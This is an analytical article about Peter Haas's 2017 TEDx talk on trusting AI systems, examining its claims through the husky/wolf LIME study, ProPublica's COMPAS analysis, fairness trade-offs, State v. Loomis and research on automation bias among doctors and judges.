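# Peter Haas's TEDx talk "The real reason to be afraid of artificial intelligence"

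## The talk, the speaker and the argument

*The real reason to be afraid of Artificial Intelligence* is a twelve-and-a-half-minute talk that Peter Haas gave in Maine in November 2017, when he was associate director of a robotics initiative at Brown University. It is mostly about machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Haas told the audience that American judges, doctors and accountants already relied on AI systems and trusted them far more than they should. He argued that these systems fail badly when they fail, and that even the people who build them cannot say why. He considered robot uprisings a side issue by comparison.

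Haas gave the talk at TEDxDirigo, a volunteer-run event that dates from 2010 and takes its name from Maine's state motto, Latin for "I lead". Local organisers run TEDx events independently, under licence from the conference organisation TED and in its short-talk format. Maine Magazine (2017) listed that year's TEDxDirigo for 4 November but gave no venue. The 2018 event drew more than 600 people to the University of New England's Portland campus, according to the university's *President Herbert gives talk as UNE hosts TEDxDirigo*. After Haas's talk, Brown University's Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative posted a notice of it on its website, headed *Peter Haas at TEDxDirigo*.

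Haas was a slightly unusual speaker for TEDxDirigo, whose organisers pick most of their speakers from people who live or work in Maine. He lived in Providence, Rhode Island, where he ran a TEDx event himself. In Motif's *Rhode Island Profile*, a 2017 interview, he explained that TED used to require its fellows to host a TEDx event, and that he had been running the one in Providence for six years, rehearsing most speakers two or three times before the day.

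### The speaker

Haas graduated from Yale in 1998 with a degree in philosophy and psychology, according to *Peter Haas*, a profile by Echoing Green, the foundation that gave him a fellowship in 2006. He then held several jobs in programming and systems administration and spent a year teaching children with hearing loss. In 2004 or 2005 (sources disagree on the year), he founded a charity, the Appropriate Infrastructure Development Group (AIDG). According to NextBillion's *Appropriate Infrastructure Development Group*, the idea came from his time volunteering in poor communities, where he had seen well-meant projects fail once donors stopped supporting them. AIDG responded by giving money and training to small local firms in Guatemala and Haiti that worked on energy, water and sanitation, according to Engineering for Change.

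He left the charity in 2014 and co-founded XactSense, a company that built drones for surveying land with lidar, which measures distance by laser. He also volunteered for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and is listed on its *Past Volunteers* page. *Peter Haas*, a short biography from his XactSense years that is still on the institute's website, gives his worry as the effect of automation and AI on the 2.7 billion people who live on less than two dollars a day. This is a development worker's concern rather than a fear of machines escaping control, and Haas returns to a version of it near the end of the 2017 talk, when he discusses jobs.

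Brown University hired Haas in April 2016. He was associate director of its Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative, under the two professors who ran it, the computer scientist Michael Littman and the psychologist Bertram Malle. The initiative aimed to find social needs that robots could meet, to advance the science and technology of such robots, and to study their effects on society and build the findings into the design. It hoped this would keep robots from replacing workers and keep access to the technology from becoming a privilege. In a career list on the freelancing site Twine, Haas says he managed four staff and two postdoctoral fellows, dealt with corporate sponsors, ran a laboratory that served 400 students and organised public outreach (Haas, in *Peter Haas*). According to his SpeakerHub profile, he also took part in research projects, some on deep learning. A transcript of *The Real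 Reason to be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence* on the site Singju Post wrongly presents him as a professor, because it includes the biography of a different Peter Haas, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

His career after the talk suggests that he does not oppose automation. He left the initiative in 2021, spent some months as a research director at the market analysis firm IDC, and taught part-time at Brown's engineering school in 2022. From 2022 to 2023 he was chief executive of Avendly, a start-up that built a robot bartender. Massachusetts then hired him to lead a new state robotics department, set up with $5 million to help the state's robotics companies grow, according to MassTech's *Announces Hiring of Industry Executive Peter Haas to Lead Initiative*. He held that post until September 2025 and now works as a speaker and consultant.

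### An earlier talk about a different disaster

Haas had given a talk with much the same structure seven years earlier. In July 2010, six months after the earthquake that destroyed much of Port-au-Prince, Haas (2010) told a TED audience in *When bad engineering makes a natural disaster even worse* that buildings, not the earthquake, had killed 220,000 people. AIDG and its partners had inspected more than 1,500 structures and kept finding the same faults. Builders had not tied walls and floor slabs properly into the columns. They had used too little concrete, and their reinforcing bars were smooth or rusted. An earthquake engineer who worked with them told Haas that there was no new research in any of it.

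He argued that the deaths were avoidable by comparing Haiti with Chile, where a much stronger earthquake struck about a month later. He said it had roughly 500 times the power of Haiti's and caused fewer than a thousand casualties. He attributed the difference to seismic standards and to confined masonry, a method that ties walls, columns and roof together so that the building moves as one piece.

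In both talks, Haas takes something frightening that seems to come from outside, an earthquake or a robot army, and tells the audience to look instead at the standards people have failed to set or follow. In 2010 he said that safe building in Haiti was "not going to take policy"; it would take training tens of thousands of masons, at a few dollars per house. In 2017, however, he asked for regulation. One likely reason for the difference is that the Haitian builders' mistakes had a known fix that masons could learn, whereas for AI, according to Haas, nobody had yet written the standard and the makers themselves could not see the fault.

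### The talk in order

Haas opens by asking who is scared of killer robots. He says he is, because he has worked on drones and could easily imagine someone strapping a machine gun to one. He lists films that taught his generation to expect a war with the machines (*2001*, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*) and mentions that Elon Musk is worried too. But he says there is some time, because the robots at his own initiative "can't even open the door yet". He calls the discussion of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, "a little bit of a distraction" from something more insidious. This opening lasts less than two minutes, including about twenty seconds in which he dismisses superintelligence.

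Haas finds it insidious that professionals treat information from an AI system as though a trusted colleague had given it to them. He worries more about how badly the systems fail than how often, saying they "do not fail gracefully". He then spends about three minutes on two cases. The first is an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the picture. The second is COMPAS, a program that gives American courts a risk score estimating how likely a defendant is to offend again.

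Haas then moves from the courtroom to his listeners' own lives. Similar systems, he says, help to decide who gets a mortgage, a job interview or Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and they are beginning to drive trucks. Any listener might be misclassified, like the dog that an algorithm mistook for a wolf. Haas doubts that such a person could do anything about it ("Probably not"). A little past the middle of the talk, he turns to remedies. He calls for standards of accountability, transparency and recourse (a practical way to contest an automated decision), and complains that an international standard is about five years away while the systems are already in use. He also asks for scepticism, and cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to suggest how readily people might defer to a machine.

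Haas then tells a story about driving across the country. He had reached Salt Lake City when it began to rain. As the road climbed into the mountains, the rain turned to snow, which soon became so thick that he could not see the tail lights ahead. The car skidded, spun a full circle one way and then the other, and left the highway. Mud covered the windows, and he sat there unable to see out, expecting another car to hit him. He says he tells the story to show how something as ordinary as a bit of rain can grow into a serious danger. With AI, he says, people are now driving in the rain, which "will" turn to snow, and the snow "could" become a blizzard.

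Before the story, Haas describes present harms. With it, he adds that they will get worse and that the time to act is while the road still looks passable. He says "We need to pause" directly afterwards, and the story shapes what "pause" means here. A driver who pauses checks the conditions and then decides whether to go on, and Haas likewise calls for checking the conditions, putting safety standards in place and asking how far to go. He does not say who should pause, which systems they should stop building or using, or for how long. It would be a stretch to read this as a call for a moratorium on research.

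Haas says the problem is urgent because no wage can compete with the price of electricity, which will make the incentive to replace human labour greater than anything since the Industrial Revolution. He expects machines to replace both fry cooks and radiologists. Five years later, he was running a restaurant robotics company. In the talk, he argues that only scepticism will help to keep people in the loop, able to review a machine's output and overrule it.

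Haas ends by saying that people should choose to be less like robots, and should build robots to be more like people. The only thing to fear, he concludes, is "our own intellectual laziness", and finally "ourselves". Given his discussion of Milgram, he fairly clearly means that people behave like robots when they carry on because an authority says so. The ending is odd because Haas blames both the habits of the people who use these systems and the lack of rules to protect everyone else, but his closing line mentions only the habits. The defendants in his COMPAS example were not lazy. They had questioned the software in court, and the court would not let them inspect it.

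### The argument

Without the stories, the talk comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems are seldom wrong, but their errors can be severe.
2. Even the developers cannot see why a system gave the answer it did.
3. Professionals trust that answer as they would trust a colleague's.
4. Talk of superintelligence distracts people from all this.

Therefore people should demand accountability, transparency and recourse, stay sceptical, and keep humans in the loop.

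The first three premises depend on one another. A rare, severe error does limited damage if somebody catches it in time. Developers could catch it by looking inside the system, but under the second premise the system is a black box. A judge or doctor could catch it by doubting the result, but under the third premise they don't. The remedies match these gaps fairly well. Transparency is for developers and inspectors, scepticism is for the professionals who use the results, and recourse is for the people affected when both fail. It also follows that putting a human in the loop, as a judge with a risk score already is, achieves little unless that human is willing to disagree with the machine.

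Unlike the others, the fourth premise concerns public attention, and the case for standards does not depend on it. Someone could take superintelligence very seriously and still want defendants to be able to contest a score.

Haas makes some of these claims more firmly than others. He is most direct about the second premise, saying that developers "have no idea what it's doing". He only implies half of the first, since he gives no error rate and says only that researchers take pride in their accuracy. He supports the third in the case of judges, mostly by asking why they would doubt software that the state bought and its IT department approved when they have heavy caseloads. He says nothing further about doctors and accountants. He introduces Compas as a source of information for judges, but at one point he speaks of people "sentenced by Compas", which suggests that the program passes sentence.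 He hedges the fourth premise, calling superintelligence only "a little bit" of a distraction, and he never says that it is impossible or that it would be harmless. He hardly hedges his forecasts about jobs.

Haas also sees benefits in AI. He says that if people work with it, they will probably be able to solve some of their greatest challenges, and that there will be new jobs for those who do. This hope depends on transparent systems, and his example is the husky classifier, whose makers got it to show which parts of the picture it had used. So the second premise must describe AI systems whose makers haven't tried to make them transparent, rather than claim that nobody will ever be able to see why an AI system did what it did. Haas also needs the method from the husky case to work on the systems that judges and doctors use.

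## Severe errors and hidden reasons: the husky and COMPAS

The husky picture comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a flawed classifier to find out whether people could spot a bad model. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the simple classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow, or something pale at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" everywhere else, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

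The researchers knew about the snow because they had put it there. Haas, however, says the scary thing is that they had no idea about it until they "rewrote the algorithm to explain itself". They did not rewrite the algorithm. The explanation came from LIME, a separate program that tests a model from outside without changing it.

### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is an explanation method, a procedure that estimates which parts of an input led a model to its output. Its user needs only to be able to send the model inputs and read the answers. For a photograph, the steps are these:

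1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives for "wolf".
4. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original than to copies with most of the picture missing.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts those probabilities from the patches left visible.
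6. Read off the patches with the largest positive weights.

Let *x* be the original picture, *z* an altered copy, *f*(*z*) the model's answer for that copy, and *z′* a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible in it. LIME chooses the weights *w* that minimize the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *w*·*z′*)² over all the copies. The factor π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*,*z*)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between copy and original grows, and σ sets how quickly. LIME also limits the number of patches in the explanation to keep it readable.

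Suppose a model gives a photograph of a husky a 90% chance of showing a wolf. Greying out the snow lowers that to 20%, while greying out the face leaves it near 90%. The snow patches therefore get large weights and the face gets almost none. Finding this out doesn't require looking inside the model.

The result holds only for inputs close to the one tested, and the method cannot explain some behaviour at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No single patch is responsible for that label, so hiding patches does not explain it.

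To see whether the explanations helped, Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look. Even so, the experiment supports Haas's remedies better than his premise that nobody can see why a system gave its answer, because people who had not built the classifier worked out what was wrong with it in one sitting.

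### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Snow was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The same paper describes a more worrying shortcut that Haas doesn't mention. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, using a collection that many researchers had used before. It got 94% of the test messages right. Using LIME, they then found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

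On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the same program scored 57.3%, when guessing would have scored 50%. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the misleading features, did worse on the test messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the wrong one. According to the paper, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would fail in the same way. The paper also cites a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the answer the model was supposed to predict.

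These accidents support Haas's first premise much better than the husky does. The programs were usually right but failed badly, without warning, when conditions changed. Their accuracy scores could not reveal the problem because the test data contained the same shortcut as the training data.

They also show that his second premise is only partly true. When Haas said that developers "have no idea" what their systems are doing, LIME had been available for more than a year, and developers could use it to find out something about that. But someone had to think of running it and know enough about the subject to see that a highlighted feature was irrelevant. This is easy when the feature is snow, but might take a radiologist when it is a faint shadow on a scan.

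Language models raise a further difficulty because they can produce fluent explanations of their answers on request. Such an explanation is another output of the same model, and it can be plausible without describing what produced the answer. To check it, someone has to change what the explanation mentions and see whether the answer changes too, which is the kind of test LIME performs.

### What ProPublica measured

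The husky classifier never harmed anyone, so Haas uses COMPAS to show what happens "in the real world". He says the program was 77% more likely to rate African-Americans than white people as potentially violent offenders. The figure comes from a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, which explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom COMPAS had assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reporters matched names and dates of birth to criminal records, and for most of the analysis they counted a new arrest within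 two years as reoffending. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

The 77% comes from a regression on 4,020 defendants. It compares black and white defendants' chances of getting a medium or high score for violence, controlling for age group, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of charge, and whether the person committed a violent offence in the next two years. The figure therefore already accounts for differences in criminal record, and Haas undersells it by leaving out the controls.

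The 77% figure is also less general than it sounds, because it describes a defendant who was unlikely to get a medium or high score. In ProPublica's model, a man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, is charged with a felony and is not violent afterwards has a 9.6% chance of such a score if he is white and 17.0% if he is black, a relative difference of 77%. For the same man under 25, the chances are 71% and 83%, a relative difference of about 16%.

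ProPublica's other main result needs no regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score for general reoffending to 44.85% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.45% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). These percentages are the false positive rates. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, rating 48% of white reoffenders low risk, compared with 28% of black reoffenders. Responsibly's *Demo*, a recalculation on a somewhat smaller selection of the same data, puts the false positive rates at 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

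These figures don't fit the first half of Haas's first premise, that AI systems are seldom wrong. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS correctly classified about 65% of defendants as low or higher risk, and its predictions of violent reoffending came true only 20% of the time. His courtroom example errs often, and its errors matter because a court may act on them.

### Two kinds of fairness

Northpointe, which made COMPAS and now trades as equivant, reanalysed the data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that a high score meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own numbers support this fairly well, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. ProPublica had counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been marked as risky, while Northpointe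 counted how many of the people marked as risky reoffended.

Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no score can satisfy both tests and also miss the same share of reoffenders in each group. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 people. In both groups, a tool marks 60% of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of the people it marks as high risk go on to reoffend.

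| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders marked high risk | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone marked high risk | 500 | 400 |
| Marked high risk but did not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The tool treats the groups equally by Northpointe's test but unequally by ProPublica's. To raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, it would have to mark 240 people in that group who would not reoffend, instead of 160. But then only half of those marked in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A, and a judge would have a reason to read the same label differently depending on the group. The tool could bring group B's share back to 60% by catching 360 of its 400 reoffenders, but it would then catch 90% of reoffenders in group B and only 60% in group A.

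Chouldechova's equation covers every case:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *PPV* is the share of people marked high risk who reoffend, and *FNR* is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If *p* differs between two groups, at least one of the other quantities must differ too. In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

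In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in general. The result holds unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the prediction is perfect. It also applies to human judges who estimate risk without software.

The equation forces some gap between the groups, but it does not fix the gap's size or which kind of error it appears in, so it does not clear COMPAS. If COMPAS had missed white reoffenders only as often as black ones, with the same *PPV* as before, the white false positive rate would have been about 32% instead of 23%, and the gap in false positive rates would have been much smaller. The reoffending rates are also open to doubt, because they count arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in *p* reflects policing. As Chouldechova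 points out, fairness is a social and ethical matter, so which error matters more depends on how a court uses the score. When a high score brings a heavier penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not reoffend receive that penalty more often in one group than in the other.

Inspecting the program would not have settled any of this, which is awkward for Haas's argument. ProPublica found the disparity using scores and public records, without seeing the formula, and someone who had the formula would still have to decide which kind of fairness to give up.

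### Secrecy and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS is a different kind of black box from the image classifier in the husky example, although Haas treats them as alike. It does not use deep learning, the layered networks behind most image classifiers. It combines a limited number of facts about a person, mostly from the criminal record, and one study found that four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests just as well. Its maker knows the weight given to each fact but keeps the weights secret, so the claim that even the developers have no idea what the system is doing is wrong for COMPAS. A court or a legislature could order the company to publish the weights, which would show how the system works. Publishing a neural network's weights would reveal much less, because a person can read every one and still not understand what the network is doing.

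However, secrecy does mislead outsiders. In 2018, researchers wrote in *Science Advances* that COMPAS used 137 inputs. The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them play no part in the risk score.

The case Haas calls disturbing is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

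Loomis argued that this breached his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose workings were a trade secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. All seven justices ruled against him, and two wrote separate opinions.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered the trade secret objection by reasoning that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers behind the report, such as his number of past arrests (12), and could offer other evidence that the score was wrong. It added that the judge had seen the same copy as he had. This answer is weak because it lets a defendant correct the facts that go into the formula but not show that the formula gives them too much weight. The judge's having the same copy doesn't help him, since it doesn't show the weights either.

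The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge of the following:

- The maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
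- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change.
- Its makers built it for decisions by the corrections department on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

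The fourth warning may already have been partly out of date. Six months earlier, the state's prison and probation agency had sent its staff a notice titled *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016). Norming a tool means setting the population it compares people against.

Haas says the court allowed COMPAS if judges used it "properly" and ruled that the defendant could not inspect the source code. This is fair on the main point, although the opinion has no separate ruling on source code. The court held that a judge may consider the score even though the maker will not disclose the method, which had the same effect for Loomis. Haas also leaves out the limits and warnings, and the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The higher court relied heavily on that statement, which nobody can check. The next section discusses how far judges follow such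 scores.

The opinion contains better evidence for Haas's argument than anything he quotes from it. Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. Anyone with the formula could have settled this, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the practice without finding out which account was true. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", but it had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief.

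Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case in October 2016. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the justices asked the federal government for its view in March 2017. Later that year they declined to take the case, which left the Wisconsin ruling in force. The state still uses COMPAS. In its report for the 2025 fiscal year, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections describes assessing people with it from intake onwards and using the results to choose their programmes and plan their supervision, as its makers intended.

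## Trust in machines and the proposed remedies

The judge who sentenced Loomis said that the COMPAS score had made no difference. If most judges could truthfully say the same, that would cast doubt on Haas's third premise, that professionals trust a machine's answer as they would a colleague's.

Trusting a machine can be reasonable. A doctor who follows a program more accurate than she is will sometimes accept its errors, but she will still do better overall than if she had ignored it. Overreliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a wrong output that one could have recognized as wrong. People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct outputs. Physicians made both mistakes in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026).

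A fair test therefore has to count both mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured two rates. The first is how often doctors who started out wrong switched to the program's answer when it was right. The second is how often doctors who started out right kept their answer when the program was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. A doctor who always followed the program would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

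### Milgram's experiments

Haas supports the third premise with the work of Stanley Milgram, a Yale psychologist. In the early 1960s, Milgram told volunteers to give a man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was Milgram's accomplice. In the baseline experiment, which Milgram published in 1963, all 40 participants went as far as 300 volts, and 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

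Haas's account mixes this experiment with later ones. In the 1963 version, the man banged on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then fell silent. The heart trouble and the screams come from later versions, in which about the same share of people continued to the highest voltage. Haas is right that the man in the lab coat had no scientific credentials, since he was a school biology teacher. But the participants took him for a Yale scientist, so they had more reason to defer to him than Haas suggests.

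Milgram thought his participants had come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have since argued that participants continued because they believed in the experiment as science and wanted to help. One piece of evidence comes from the experimenter's four scripted replies to reluctant participants. Only the last, that the participant had no other choice, was plainly an order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in the 2000s, nobody who heard that reply continued, although those people had already balked three times.

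Haas calls AI "Milgram's ultimate authority figure", but the comparison is loose. A risk score is advice rather than an order. Milgram's participants also continued despite believing they were hurting someone, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour because a program marked the scan clear doesn't know anything is wrong. Overreliance mostly involves believing something false, so Haas's earlier comparison with a trusted colleague describes it better. Milgram's results also suggest that people are less likely to obey a remote authority. When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the highest shock.

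*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), by Paul Robinette and co-authors at Georgia Tech, describes the experiment closest to what Haas describes. In it, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot to a meeting room. For some of them the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, and a researcher told others that it had broken down. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar back exit instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in by, and all of them followed it. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

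The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists more ordinary explanations that they also considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, or may have thought that following the robot was part of the task. These explanations are hard to rule out in any staged fire, so the study is only weak evidence about what people would do in a real one.

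### When the machine is wrong

The evidence from radiology is better because reading scans is the participants' normal work. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group did so 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%. The most experienced group had only five people, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The right and wrong suggestions were also for different scans, so the radiologists might have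 made some of these errors without any suggestion.

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham addressed that problem by having ten readers interpret cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these scans slightly less. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, however, the readers were right more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). A likely reason is that a false alarm gives readers a particular spot to check and dismiss, whereas they have no such prompt when the AI misses a cancer.

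Chatbots mislead people too. In *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, gave 359 people seven short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had rigged to give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one. People working alone got 46% right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong, even though they consulted it only about half the time. They were also more confident than those working alone, at 77% against 65%.

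When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 80% of the time. This figure is widely cited, but it overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have given the obvious but wrong answer anyway. The drop from 46% to 32% is a fairer measure.

People who know about the problem can still be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the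 others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

In all these experiments, the researchers made the machines' errors far more common than they would be in a good product, so the results measure how much harm an error does once it happens but give little evidence of how often errors happen. For comparison, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that its model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's output in only 32 (0.6%). This fits Haas's first premise, that errors are rare but severe, fairly well.

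Haas did not mention a slower danger, that doctors who use AI might get worse at working without it. Evidence on this conflicts. A Polish study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced an AI that points out polyps. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A change in patients or the season could also explain the drop, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review.

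*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps more often with the tool, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from their results before. The Norwegian study is larger and followed the same doctors throughout, which makes it somewhat more convincing, but with only 13 doctors it could easily have missed a small loss of skill.

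### Judges and risk scores

Haas says much more about judges than about doctors, but his premise fits judges less well. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and made release without payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that if judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. In Virginia, where a score identified low-risk, non-violent offenders who could avoid jail or prison, the median judge followed about 40% of its recommendations.

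The scores had some effect on sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared Virginia offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time. They were also lenient with young defendants, who were rated high risk largely because of their age. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. Following the algorithm strictly would have put fewer people behind bars but led to longer sentences for the young.

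Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than believing it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies a 2011 reform in Kentucky, where judges already saw risk predictions. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the reform added an explicit recommendation not to require money bail. Lenient decisions rose by about half, or 10 to 15 percentage points, even though the judges learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because some of the blame goes to whoever wrote the rule if the defendant commits another crime.

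Interviews with judges in four large courts also suggest that judges place less trust in the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that the judges cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased the pressures of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Haas is right about the caseloads, but these judges used the scores as justification more than they deferred to them.

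A human in the loop who often overrules the machine is not necessarily good at catching its errors, and can make the outcome less fair. A judge who jails someone with a low score has usually not found a fault in the software, but may be stricter than the legislature wanted or may fear the next election. In the Virginia courts where scores had the most influence, racial disparities grew after the scores were introduced, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores.

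The two professions differ mainly in what they want from the machine. Radiologists want the answer to the same question the program is designed to answer, and they can do little to check a confident answer except look at the scan again. Judges also have other aims, such as sparing young defendants or avoiding blame, so they may depart from a score even if they think it is accurate. People defer most when they want only the right answer and checking it takes effort. Haas's third premise therefore holds up well for doctors but rather badly for judges, even though he spends minutes on judges and mentions doctors only in passing.

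### People in the loop

Haas relies on human overseers to catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make things worse by making flawed software seem legitimate and letting agencies blame the person overseeing it. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests. A public body would then review the agency's justification.

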